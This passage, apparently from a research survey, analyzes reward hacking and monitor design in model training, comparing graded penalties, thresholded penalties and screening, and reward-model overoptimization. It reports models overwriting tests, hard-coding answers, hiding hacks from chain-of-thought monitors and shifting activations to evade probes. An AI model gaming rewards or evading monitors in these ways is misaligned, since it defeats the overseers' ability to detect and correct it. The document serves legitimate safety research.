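None of these studies compares the two methods at equal reward, which would require stopping both runs at the same score and measuring image quality independently. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that backpropagation reaches high scores, and the hacking that comes with them, in far fewer steps. A generator that collapses after 1,000 updates may be no worse than one that reaches the same score after 200,000. The two-feature probe suggests that backpropagation could be worse at equal reward because it follows errors that are hard to detect from samples. But both methods have the same gradient on average when they train the same noisy generator on the same differentiable reward, so they could also take much the same path at different speeds.

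### What a KL penalty changes

The usual defense is a penalty on distance from the original model. Liang and colleagues tested it in policy-gradient training and concluded that it "primarily changes the optimization timescale". Penalized runs took longer to reach a given reward, but they showed similar hacks to unpenalized runs at similar rewards. This comparison does hold the reward roughly equal, though it relies on inspecting images. It also doesn't compare policy gradients with backpropagation.

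The mathematics partly explains the result. He and colleagues use the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β:

p*(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(s(x)/β),

where π_ref is the original model and s is the reward. Take two outputs that the original model produces equally often. If the scorer wrongly prefers the worse one, the trained policy will produce it more often at every value of β. A larger β only makes the preference weaker.

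The KL penalty is more useful when the monitor's errors are on outputs that the original model rarely produces. In the two-feature example, moving the average of u even slightly makes the outputs very unlike the original ones. For the policy that best balances the score against a KL penalty, 98% of the drop in score therefore comes from actual reductions in cheating, for any β. So a KL penalty can block exploits that require unusual outputs, but it does much less against hacks that the original model already produces fairly often. Images with plain backgrounds may be one of these hacks, which would fit what Liang and colleagues saw.

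He and colleagues are more optimistic about the penalty but object that it slows learning, because it also holds back outputs that the reward scores correctly. They apply it only where the reward looks unreliable. Their method ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other scorers, and treats an image as suspicious if the training reward ranks it much higher than the others do. Penalizing about 10% of the images was enough to prevent hacking in their experiments. The additional scorers supply information about e that the original score can't.

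Liang and colleagues instead added a human-preference score to the reward for correct objects. This brought back richer backgrounds and delayed hacking, but shortcuts could still dominate in long enough runs, so they also recommend stopping early. For backpropagation, Clark and colleagues compared early stopping, a KL penalty and the simpler method of shrinking the learned weight change after training. Shrinking the change worked best, judged by how well training on one scorer carried over to another.

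### Critics that teach a generator to pass

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is designed to train one network by backpropagation through another, which acts as a monitor. The first network, the generator, produces images, and the second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training uses the derivative of the discriminator's output to adjust the generator so that its images are more likely to pass as real.

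Early GANs often failed because the discriminator separated real images from generated ones too sharply. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) analyzed the case where real and generated images occupy thin regions of image space that barely overlap. A perfect discriminator then exists, and its output is flat almost everywhere around both regions, so the generator receives no gradient. They also froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The gradient that reached the generator shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates. A discriminator in this state behaves like a thresholded monitor, because it classifies images correctly but gives the generator little or no gradient to follow.

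*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the discriminator with a critic that outputs an unbounded score and whose slope has a fixed upper limit. In the paper's example, real data lie on one line and generated data lie on a parallel line at a distance θ. A perfect discriminator separates the lines equally well at θ = 1 and θ = 0.01, so its accuracy doesn't measure whether the generator is getting closer. If the critic's slope can be at most 1, the largest possible gap between its average scores on the two lines is exactly θ. This gap shrinks as the generated data approach the real data, and the critic's derivative gives the direction in which to move them.

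These critics are designed to have a useful slope far from the boundary, which also makes a monitor easy to learn to pass. This is less of a problem in a GAN for two reasons. First, the aim is for generated images to become indistinguishable from real ones, so passing a good enough critic is success. Second, the critic keeps learning, with five updates for each generator update in the standard Wasserstein set-up, so it soon trains on the images that exploit its errors. A monitor that stays frozen while a policy trains against it keeps its errors. Retraining the monitor would bring the set-up closer to a GAN, but someone would have to label the policy's new outputs correctly, whereas in a GAN the source of each image is already known.

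### Language models and sampled text

When a judge reads a model's text, backpropagation from the score to the model's weights can't get through the random draw that picks each token. With the randomness held fixed, a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the chosen token, so the derivative through it is zero. The judge's score does have a derivative with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens it reads, but a small step from one token's embedding usually doesn't reach another's.

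A probe on the policy's activations avoids this break, so backpropagation through the probe can train the policy to represent a cheat differently while writing the same words.

A judge's gradient can still help train a language model if it is used to decide which tokens get the credit. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to open-ended tasks such as answering medical questions. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas Grad2Reward uses the judge's gradient to divide the reward among the tokens.

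1. A frozen copy of the original policy acts as the judge. It reads the answer and a criterion and outputs True or False.
2. If the verdict is True, one backward pass computes gₜ, the gradient of the log-probability of that verdict with respect to eₜ, the embedding of token t.
3. The product bₜ = gₜ·eₜ estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict.
4. A softmax turns these numbers into positive shares αₜ that add up to 1, and token t receives αₜ times the reward for meeting the criterion.
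5. Each token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer, and a token-level version of GRPO trains on these returns.

The policy still learns from sampled answers, not by following the judge's gradient toward a higher score. The method uses the gradient only to change how the reward is divided within each answer. The gradient comes from the probability of the verdict, so anyone with the judge's weights can compute it even if the judge outputs only True or False.

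Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, with a larger model as the grader. The score was 32.2 before training, 39.5 after ordinary GRPO and 44.5 with token-level credit. On this and another medical benchmark, token-level credit matched ordinary GRPO in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps. A grader from a different developer also preferred the models trained with token-level credit, which makes it less likely that they had only learned to score well with the grader used in training.

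The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. When Zhang and colleagues divided the reward according to the gradient's size alone, the HealthBench score was 38.7 or 38.0, depending on how they measured size. Both scores are slightly lower than ordinary GRPO's, so dividing credit poorly can be worse than dividing it equally.

Token-level credit could also speed up reward hacking, because the gradient identifies the tokens that influenced the judge, whether or not they made the answer better. If a judge accepts a cheating program because it prints "All tests passed!", ordinary GRPO would reinforce that line no more than the rest of the program. Grad2Reward would probably give most of the credit to the tokens in that line and, through the summed returns, to the tokens leading up to it.

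## Graded penalties, thresholded penalties and screening compared

A training run can use a monitor without differentiating it. The run can subtract the monitor's score from the reward, subtract a fixed amount when the score passes a threshold, or drop the flagged answers and train on the rest. Wong and colleagues compared these three designs on the same model and task.

### The experiment

Wong and colleagues used GRPO to train the language model Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems of medium and hard difficulty. Before training, the model solved about 20% of them. It could cheat by overwriting run_tests(). The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors worked only from its answers. The researchers ran each configuration with ten random seeds. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs.

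A run counted as hacking if answers that exploited the loophole came to outnumber correct ones. It counted as degenerate if fewer than about 6% of its answers were correct.

The main probe learned from general examples of deception, not from this hack. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model. Both had thresholds meant to give a false-positive rate of 5% or less. On the programming task, the probe caught 51% of the hacks and flagged 9.6% of the acceptable answers, while the judge caught 67% and flagged 3.5%.

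The three designs used these outputs as follows.

- A graded penalty subtracts the score, between 0 and 1, times a weight. The standard weight is 3.0. (Useful judge scores were bunched near the bottom of the scale, so the judge's scores were stretched to put its threshold at 0.5.)
- A thresholded penalty subtracts the full 3.0 from every flagged answer and nothing from the others.
- Screening removes flagged answers before GRPO computes the group's mean and standard deviation, and leaves them out of the policy-gradient update. The KL penalty still applies to them.

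The table applies each design to a made-up group of four wrong answers. The threshold is 0.48, the probe's standard threshold.

| Answer | Task reward | Score | Advantage, graded | Advantage, thresholded | Advantage, screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.52 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | 0.30 | −1.12 | −0.58 | −0.71 |
| Hack | 3.5 | 0.90 | +0.07 | −0.58 | none |
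| Hack | 3.5 | 0.40 | +1.57 | +1.73 | +1.41 |

All three designs reinforce the hack the monitor missed. The graded penalty also penalizes one honest failure twice as much as the other, so it teaches the model to lower its monitor score even among answers well below the threshold. The thresholded penalty treats the two honest failures alike and discourages the hack the monitor caught. Screening does not directly discourage that hack.

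### Suppression against evasion

Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty's weight (1.5, 3.0 or 6.0) and the threshold. To compare configurations, they defined monitor reward dominance as the average size of the monitor's penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps, before hacking emerges.

As a rough illustration, an early answer earns about 1.1 from the task on average, with 0.5 for compiling and a 20% chance of another 3.0. If the monitor flags 10% of answers and each loses 3.0, the average penalty is 0.3 and the dominance is 0.27. If the monitor's scores average 0.2, a graded penalty of the same weight averages 0.6 and the dominance is 0.55. Doubling the weight raises the dominance to 1.09.

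Configurations with greater dominance tended to have a smaller share of runs that hacked or degenerated (correlation −0.65). Light penalties and strict thresholds did not reduce hacking at all. In those runs the model didn't need to evade the monitor, because hacking increased its reward despite the occasional penalty.

But greater dominance also went with more representation evasion. The correlation between dominance and drift was −0.24, where more negative drift means more evasion. This relationship is weak, since dominance accounts for about 6% of the variation in drift, compared with 42% of the variation in hacking. For judges, dominance ranged only from 0 to 0.15, which is too narrow for a useful analysis.

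Dominance measures how large the penalty is, but not how much it reveals about the score. A graded penalty usually increases both, while a heavier thresholded penalty increases only the size. The correlations therefore don't show whether graded penalties encourage evasion because they reveal more about the score or because they take up more of the reward. Separating these explanations would require graded and thresholded runs with equal dominance.

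The results also come from one small model and from loopholes that researchers could label exactly. Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways and that hacks in real training are likely to be more varied.

### When hacking still pays

A monitor can fail without any evasion if the penalty is too small. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated monitor that has the correct labels but gets a random 10% of them wrong. A hack earns 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing, and loses 3.0 with a probability of 90%:

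0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8.

By the time hacking usually breaks out, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. False alarms hit 10% of honest attempts, so the average is

0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

Honesty pays better, and the model has no reason to switch.

The same calculation works for any monitor. If it flags a share R of hacks and a share F of honest attempts, and honest attempts succeed with probability p, then honest attempts earn more reward on average than hacks when the penalty exceeds 3(1 − p) / (R − F). The next table uses p = 0.35 and the rates that Wong and colleagues measured for the probe and judge on the programming task.

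| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Hack earns | Honest attempt earns | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, random errors | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 70% accurate, random errors | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 | 4.7 |
| Probe, loosest threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 0.86 | 0.36 | 4.0 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 | 3.1 |

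By this estimate, a penalty of 3.0 is too small to make the standard probe effective even if the model never learns to evade it, so its failure isn't by itself evidence of evasion. A penalty of 6.0 would be enough for every monitor in the table, which fits the finding that heavier penalties suppress hacking better.

The incentive to hack is nearly the same under the 70% accurate monitor (an advantage of 0.75) and the standard probe (0.71). Yet Wong and colleagues found that the simulated monitors, at both 70% and 90% accuracy, did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. This is probably because the model can't learn to exploit random errors.

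Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of hacks at the start of training. The first monitor's errors are random, so every kind of hack earns an average reward of 0.8. The second misses exactly the hacks that come with a written explanation, so those hacks earn 3.5 and all others earn 0.5. Training then favors explained hacks, and as they make up a larger share of all hacks, the second monitor's recall falls from 90% toward zero.

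The real judge had flaws of this kind. An explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks without a monitor and in 29% when the judge supplied a penalty. Printouts of labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only slightly with the judge's errors (its correlation with accuracy was about −0.03), but training still made both more common.

Other judges had the same weaknesses. In the first three runs against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. An operator who checks the trained model with a different judge would therefore still miss many of the new hacks. More capable judges held up better as training monitors, even though all the judges had performed similarly beforehand.

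Easier problems also reduced hacking. When Wong and colleagues used problems that the model initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, compared with all of them on the standard problems. The payoff sum doesn't explain this, since an unmonitored hack earns 3.5 at any difficulty. A better explanation is that when most answers in a group are correct, a hack earns no more than they do, so it gets little reinforcement.

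### Collapse under a heavy graded penalty

When the graded probe penalty had double weight, 40% of runs degenerated. In one run that Wong and colleagues describe, the probe penalized the model consistently for about 250 steps, and nearly all its flags were false alarms. The model then switched to answers that no longer attempted the problem, so both correctness and the monitor's penalty fell to zero. Typical answers in collapsed runs were short valid programs, such as one that returned its input unchanged or one that printed "Hello, world!".

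This happens because a graded penalty takes something from nearly every answer. Few honest answers get a score of exactly zero, so in effect the monitor raises a partial false alarm on each of them. Suppose an honest attempt gets a score of 0.4 and succeeds 20% of the time. With a weight of 6.0, it earns on average

0.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 − 0.4 × 6.0 = −1.3.

The "Hello, world!" program had a score of 0.14 and received a reward of −0.32, so giving up got a higher reward than trying. At this weight, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success gets a lower reward on average than a trivial program if the attempt's score is more than 0.1 higher, even if that difference has nothing to do with hacking.

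A thresholded penalty of the same weight is less likely to have this effect. If the monitor flags 9.6% of honest attempts, an honest attempt loses 0.58 on average, slightly less than its expected reward of 0.6 for being correct.

GRPO can then make the collapse permanent. In a group where most answers have large penalties, a trivial program gets a high advantage even though its reward is negative. Once nearly every answer is trivial, the rewards tie and learning stops.

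Wong and colleagues count these collapses as monitor evasion. Drift averaged −0.62 in the runs that collapsed against a probe, compared with −0.24 in ordinary runs with a thresholded probe penalty. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed, and two of those had a different cause, a reward for passing some of the tests.

### What screening leaves in place

Screening with a probe prevented representation drift completely. To see why, suppose the monitor wrongly flags half of a group of honest failures. A thresholded penalty gives the flagged answers an advantage of −1 and the others +1, so training favors anything that lowers the monitor's score. Under screening, the remaining answers all earn 0.5, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't reward a lower score.

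However, screened models still learned to hack through semantic evasion, and screening did not help when the monitor was a judge. Screening keeps caught hacks from influencing training, so it never teaches the model to avoid them, and any hack the monitor misses still earns its full reward.

Wong and colleagues screened out every true hack using the correct labels, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted an answer as a hack only if it both overwrote the tests and was wrong. Correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, and failed attempts to overwrite them, therefore stayed in training and reinforced overwriting.

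Screening can even make overwriting the tests look better than answering honestly. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time, whether or not it overwrites the tests. Of 100 answers that overwrite them, 20 are correct, 70 are successful hacks and 10 fail even their own tests. Screening removes the 70 hacks, and the remaining 30 answers earn an average reward of 2.5. Honest answers average 1.1 because screening doesn't remove their failures. With perfect labels and a penalty of 3.0 instead of screening, answers that overwrite the tests would also average 1.1, so overwriting would bring no advantage.

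An independent experiment found the same weakness. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve by opening a forbidden file. Before computing advantages, they dropped every attempt that opened the file. This prevented the cheating in only one of three runs, whereas subtracting a probe's score from the reward worked in every version they tried.

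Wong and colleagues recommend combining probe-based screening with a loose threshold, so that screening also removes many of the attempted hacks. They tried this in a second environment, where the model gave medical advice and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In a test beforehand, the threshold flagged 48% of acceptable answers. Screening and easier questions together cut sycophantic answers by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

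It worked less well in a third environment, where the model wrote short biographies and could earn reward by inventing facts. The improved probe design reduced hacking by only 9 points, and screening made it slightly less effective. A stronger judge with a looser threshold reduced hacking by 86.2 points. In the conference abstract, Wong and colleagues reported that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% in these two environments. In the November version, they report that it returned to pre-training levels in only some cases, and that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance.

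### Low scores from a damaged monitor

A monitor can lose much of its accuracy even if the model never hacks. In one run, Wong and colleagues penalized answers using the probe with its loosest threshold. At the start, the probe flagged about 60% of answers, all of them wrongly. Over 400 steps, the share of flagged answers fell almost to zero and drift reached −0.2, but the model did not start hacking.

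Training had made the probe worse at detecting hacks, although the answers and the flags suggested success. Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored examples of hacks, using the trained model's activations, and found that its recall had fallen from 89% before training to 48%. The penalty had removed false alarms by changing activations that the probe also needed to detect real hacks. If the model had started to hack later, the probe would probably have missed about half of the cases.

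Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found a similar problem with a different kind of monitor. Their model could cheat on programming tasks by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. The monitor cut off the model's reasoning after the first quarter, sampled four answers, and used the share that matched the model's final answer as its score. A high score suggested that the model had settled on a shortcut early, and training penalized scores above the group's average.

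Three runs that differed only in their random seed all ended with a median score of zero. Hacks made up 9.4% of answers in one run, 13.3% in another and 93.0% in the third. The run with the most hacking had the lowest average score. Models trained this way learned to open their reasoning with generic planning, which delayed the hack until after the cut.

Zhou and Tao also trained against a probe, whose score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step. The simpler cause here was that they had validated the probe at the end of the program but read it during training at the end of an extra message, where it didn't work. The model hacked in all three runs. In both experiments the scores were low despite the hacking, which was detected only by running the programs on hidden tests.

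### Whether a reward penalty changes activations

Fel and colleagues argue that a penalty applied only through the reward should in theory change which answers the model writes, not the score of a given answer, because a policy-gradient update omits the gradient through the probe. They tested this argument against backpropagation through the score.

Their experiments partly support the argument. In the arithmetic puzzles, a probe detected attempts to open the forbidden file with 98% accuracy before training. Fel and colleagues later tested the same probe on the same stored attempts, using the trained models' activations. Accuracy fell to 57%, close to chance, after training with gradients through the score, and to 87–90% after training without them.

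So the probe became less accurate even without those gradients. But in one of these versions, a separate frozen model read the answers, so the trained model's own activations could not affect its reward. This suggests that some of the drop in accuracy came from ordinary changes during training.

A second experiment, on harmful requests, supports the same conclusion. Fel and colleagues measured how often the original probe scored a harmful answer above a safe one. For one model, the rate was 87% before training. It was 84% after training with a penalty, whether the penalty was based on the model's own activations or came from a frozen copy, and 64% after training with gradients through the score. A second model showed a similar pattern, though there was only one run of each kind.

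In Wong and colleagues' experiments, every run with a probe penalty eventually showed representation evasion. They describe this result as contrary to *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues, and conclude that ordinary reward penalties are enough to encourage such evasion.

The forum essay *No, detached linear probes won't save us* similarly argues that a model's activations are a consequence of its actions as well as a cause, so training will reinforce any rewarded action that the probe doesn't detect. This explains semantic evasion well but doesn't fully explain drift, which is measured by comparing scores on the same text.

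Wong and colleagues penalized the probe's score at layer 22 of 36 and found strong drift there, some at layer 18, none at layer 9 and slightly positive drift at layers 27 and 35. This pattern looks like a response to the penalty, but they chose layer 22 because the probe was most accurate there, so a general change in how the model represents hacking might also be most visible at that layer.

The screened runs are better evidence that the penalty matters, because some of those models also learned to hack, yet their activations did not drift. The two sets of results may also be compatible, since the penalties used by Fel and colleagues suppressed cheating within about ten updates, whereas the models in the other study drifted after hacking had already become common. Together, the experiments suggest that a reward penalty damages a probe much less than backpropagation does, but that operators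 shouldn't assume it does no damage.

Training new linear probes on the changed activations can repair some of the damage. Fel and colleagues recovered 97–98% accuracy this way in the puzzle task, even for the models trained with gradients through the score. Training new probes requires labeled examples of the behavior, which a developer may not have for an unknown hack.

### Penalties on reasoning

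A model can also hide a hack from a monitor that reads its chain of thought. Baker and colleagues tested this on programming tasks where the model could edit the tests but was instructed not to. Their monitor, GPT-4o, read only the chain of thought. The model earned reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This is an extreme thresholded penalty, because a flagged answer loses its entire reward.

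The model trained with the monitor found more genuine solutions and cheated less than one trained without it. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero even though its exact scores were hidden. The model wrote plausible plans for fixing the code and then changed a test instead.

Baker and colleagues point out that such simple cheats went undetected only because the monitor couldn't see the model's actions. They expect models to find it harder to carry out complex hacks without revealing them in their reasoning, although more capable models may need to write down less.

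They also tried using the monitor only to select finished answers, not in training. For each problem, they sampled up to 32 answers and took the first one that passed the monitor. The rate of cheating among accepted answers stayed low for the model trained without the monitor, but began to rise quickly about a quarter of the way through training for the model trained against it. However, halfway through training, the model trained without the monitor often failed to produce any acceptable answer in 32 attempts.

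Restricting the monitor to final outputs doesn't fully protect the reasoning either. Zhou and Tao cite evidence that training on outputs alone can obscure the chain of thought, and that the effect can spread to other tasks. Baker and colleagues had suggested that this could happen because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write acceptable answers may also change how it reasons.

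The policy gradient creates another route because it reinforces reasoning according to the reward of the answer that follows. Suppose an answer loses 1 point if it mentions a shortcut, and 80% of answers mention the shortcut when the reasoning does, compared with 20% when it doesn't. The average penalty is then 0.8 points after reasoning that mentions the shortcut and 0.2 points after reasoning that omits it, so training favors reasoning that omits the shortcut even though no monitor reads the reasoning.

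A developer could address the effect of shared weights by using separate models for the reasoning and the answer. The developer could address the effect of the shared reward by excluding the output penalty from the advantage for reasoning tokens.

Some rewards are more likely than others to cause these problems. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes sorting rewards by whether they conflict with readable reasoning, support it or have no bearing on it. In one task, the model had to track a series of coin flips. A length penalty forced it to abbreviate, and readers could no longer tell exactly what it was reasoning about. A penalty for mentioning a hack creates a similar conflict if the task still rewards the hack.

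Screening might reduce the pressure on reasoning, since dropping an answer doesn't lower the reward for the reasoning before it. But Wong and colleagues turned off the chain of thought, so their comparison didn't test this.

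## Learned judges that give fine scores

In the coding experiments, a program supplied the main reward and the monitor only corrected it. No program can grade advice, essays or most conversation, so developers often use a reward model's score as the whole reward. Training can still raise such a score even when the answers can't get any better.

Suppose all eight answers in a GRPO group are correct and equally useful. A pass/fail reward would give the policy nothing to learn from them. A reward model might score them between 4.1 and 4.3, and GRPO would magnify these small differences into full-sized advantages, even though any ranking of equally good answers is an error.

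Such errors are consistent because a reward model is a fixed function of the text. If it gives slightly higher scores to answers that open with a compliment, it keeps doing so, and the policy can learn to open with one.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can improve when it is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Collecting human judgments throughout training was too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the scores from both the smaller models and the 6-billion-parameter model.

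The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Liang and colleagues later found much the same for image generators.

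Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall. If the score is true quality X plus such noise Z, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score times Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). Expected quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, but it never declines as the score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or a different cause.

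Direct alignment methods, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Raising K far above log M therefore brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimization. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality and reward models of 0.6 to 4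 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, √log M explained 99% of the variation in the smallest reward model's peak gain, log M almost as much, and M itself 57%. This 500-fold increase in data multiplies √log M by only 1.4. Reaching the peak also requires knowing when to stop. Aouad and colleagues determined this from the true score, which an operator usually can't see.

### Measuring errors between equally good answers

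Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that the usual tests of reward models don't account for ties. These tests mostly measure whether a model scores a good answer above a bad one, which the best models do very reliably. But many questions have several equally good answers, and a model can pass the tests while ranking those answers arbitrarily.

They assume that the answers to a prompt fall into a limited number of quality classes, numbered with whole numbers u. Let r be the reward model's score and ε a tolerance, so that score differences of ε or less count as ties. They define two measures for a pair of answers a and b:

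- Discriminative ability is the probability that r(a) > r(b) + ε when a is better than b.
- Specificity is the probability that r(a) and r(b) differ by at most ε when a and b are equally good.

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. If no two answers are equally good, discriminative ability at zero tolerance equals ordinary ranking accuracy.

The example prompt is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", with six correct answers and two wrong ones. The table lists the scores two widely used reward models gave to seven of these eight answers.

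| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | yes | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | yes | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | yes | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | no | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | no | −21.9 | 0.031 |

With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of only 25%. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM has a discriminative ability of 58.3% and a specificity of 18.7%. The answers "Djokovic" and "Farah" are equally correct, but Skywork V1 scores them 18 points apart.

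If a GRPO group contained only the five correct answers in the table, Skywork's scores would give Djokovic an advantage of +1.09 and Farah −1.40. Training would make the policy less likely to name the men's doubles champions, even though those answers are correct. A correct yes/no verdict on each answer would give all five an advantage of zero.

### A continuous score against a well-placed threshold

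Viswanathan and colleagues model the score as

r = s·u + d + η,

where s is the gap between neighboring quality classes, d is a constant for the prompt, and η is the reward model's error. They call η noise, although it is a fixed function of the answer that a policy can learn. Suppose η is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The score ranges of different classes then don't overlap, so the model always ranks a better answer higher.

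All quantities are in units of s, and ε is between 0 and 1. The difference t between two answers' errors has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1, with its peak at 0.

1. If a is one class better than b, their scores differ by 1 + t. The difference is at most ε when t is at most ε − 1, which has probability ε²/2. Discriminative ability is therefore 1 − ε²/2.
2. If a and b are equally good, their scores differ by t. The size of t is greater than ε with probability (1 − ε)². Specificity is therefore 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).
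3. The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε². It is highest at ε = ⅔, where it equals 5/6.

| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| ⅔ | 78% | 89% | 83% |

Suppose there are only two classes, good and bad, and a threshold sits halfway between their average scores. Every good answer passes and every bad one fails, so both measures and their average are 100%.

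The 5/6 limit depends on noise that fills the whole range. If the noise never exceeds a quarter of the gap, equally good answers differ by less than half the gap and unequal ones by more. The raw score then also gets a perfect result when the tolerance is set to half the gap. Training has no such tolerance, though, because GRPO uses every difference in score, however small, so measuring with ε = 0 describes training better.

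The result also has weaker implications for training than it may seem to. As long as the noise stays below half the gap, the highest-scoring answer to any prompt is one of the best answers, so a policy that fully maximized the raw score would also maximize quality. The harm comes when a policy can't yet answer every prompt correctly. Suppose a writing style raises the average noise by 0.4 but lowers the success rate from 80% to 50%. The average raw score rises by 0.1, so training favors the style. With the threshold, the average reward falls by 0.3.

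### When the assumptions fail

Real errors can be larger than half the gap. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis with normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit. The threshold still has the higher average of the two measures, but it no longer preserves the full ranking. The next table uses their formulas, with the threshold at the midpoint and no tolerance for the raw score.

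| Standard deviation of the noise | Good above bad, raw score | Good above bad, threshold | Bad above good, raw score | Bad above good, threshold | Equally good answers separated by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ of the gap | 99.8% | 95.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 4% |
| ½ of the gap | 92% | 71% | 8% | 2.5% | 27% |
| the whole gap | 76% | 48% | 24% | 10% | 43% |

The threshold turns many correct rankings and some wrong ones into ties. In every row, the raw score differs between equally good answers. When the noise is as large as the gap, the thresholded score also differs for 43% of pairs of equally good answers, so a policy can still gain by learning whatever moves an answer across the threshold.

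A misplaced threshold has the same weakness even when the noise is small. In the earlier example with evenly spread noise, moving the threshold up by a tenth of the gap makes it fail 10% of the good answers and give different verdicts to 18% of pairs of good answers. A threshold at the average score of the good answers fails half of them and gives different verdicts to half the pairs. No single threshold is likely to suit every prompt, because training on comparisons determines only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. A score of −8.2 was good on the Wimbledon question but could be poor on another.

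Quality may also be continuous. Viswanathan and colleagues consider this unrealistic because people can perceive only so many differences between answers. That seems right for a question about tennis champions but less obvious for an essay. If quality is continuous, two answers almost never tie, so there are almost no ties on which to measure specificity. Any threshold then discards some of the true ranking. For example, dividing evenly distributed quality into five equal classes would tie a fifth of all pairs. This matters little if the reward model couldn't rank those pairs reliably anyway, but an accurate model would lose correct rankings.

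### Finding the classes by clustering

An operator doesn't know where the classes lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them separately for each group of answers. They use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with a few randomly chosen units switched off, and they treat scores that change a lot between runs as uncertain. The method works with an existing reward model without further training.

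1. Score every answer in the group.
2. Score each answer four more times with 2% dropout, and calculate the standard deviation of these scores.
3. For each pair of answers, treat the two scores as independent normal variables with these standard deviations. Calculate the probability that they differ by less than a chosen amount Δ.
4. Merge answers into clusters, starting with the most similar. Stop when a further merge would put together a pair whose probability is below a chosen level p*.
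5. Rank the clusters by average score and give every answer in a cluster its rank, a whole number, as the reward.

The researchers used 13 handwritten prompts to choose Δ and p* for each reward model. For Skywork V1, they chose Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8.

Suppose each Wimbledon score in the table has a standard deviation of 1. Two answers can then share a cluster if their scores are less than about 8.8 apart. The method puts Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the upper cluster, and Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis in the lower one. Clustering removes the small errors that ranked the first three against each other, but it can't correct the large errors that put two correct answers in the lower cluster with the wrong ones.

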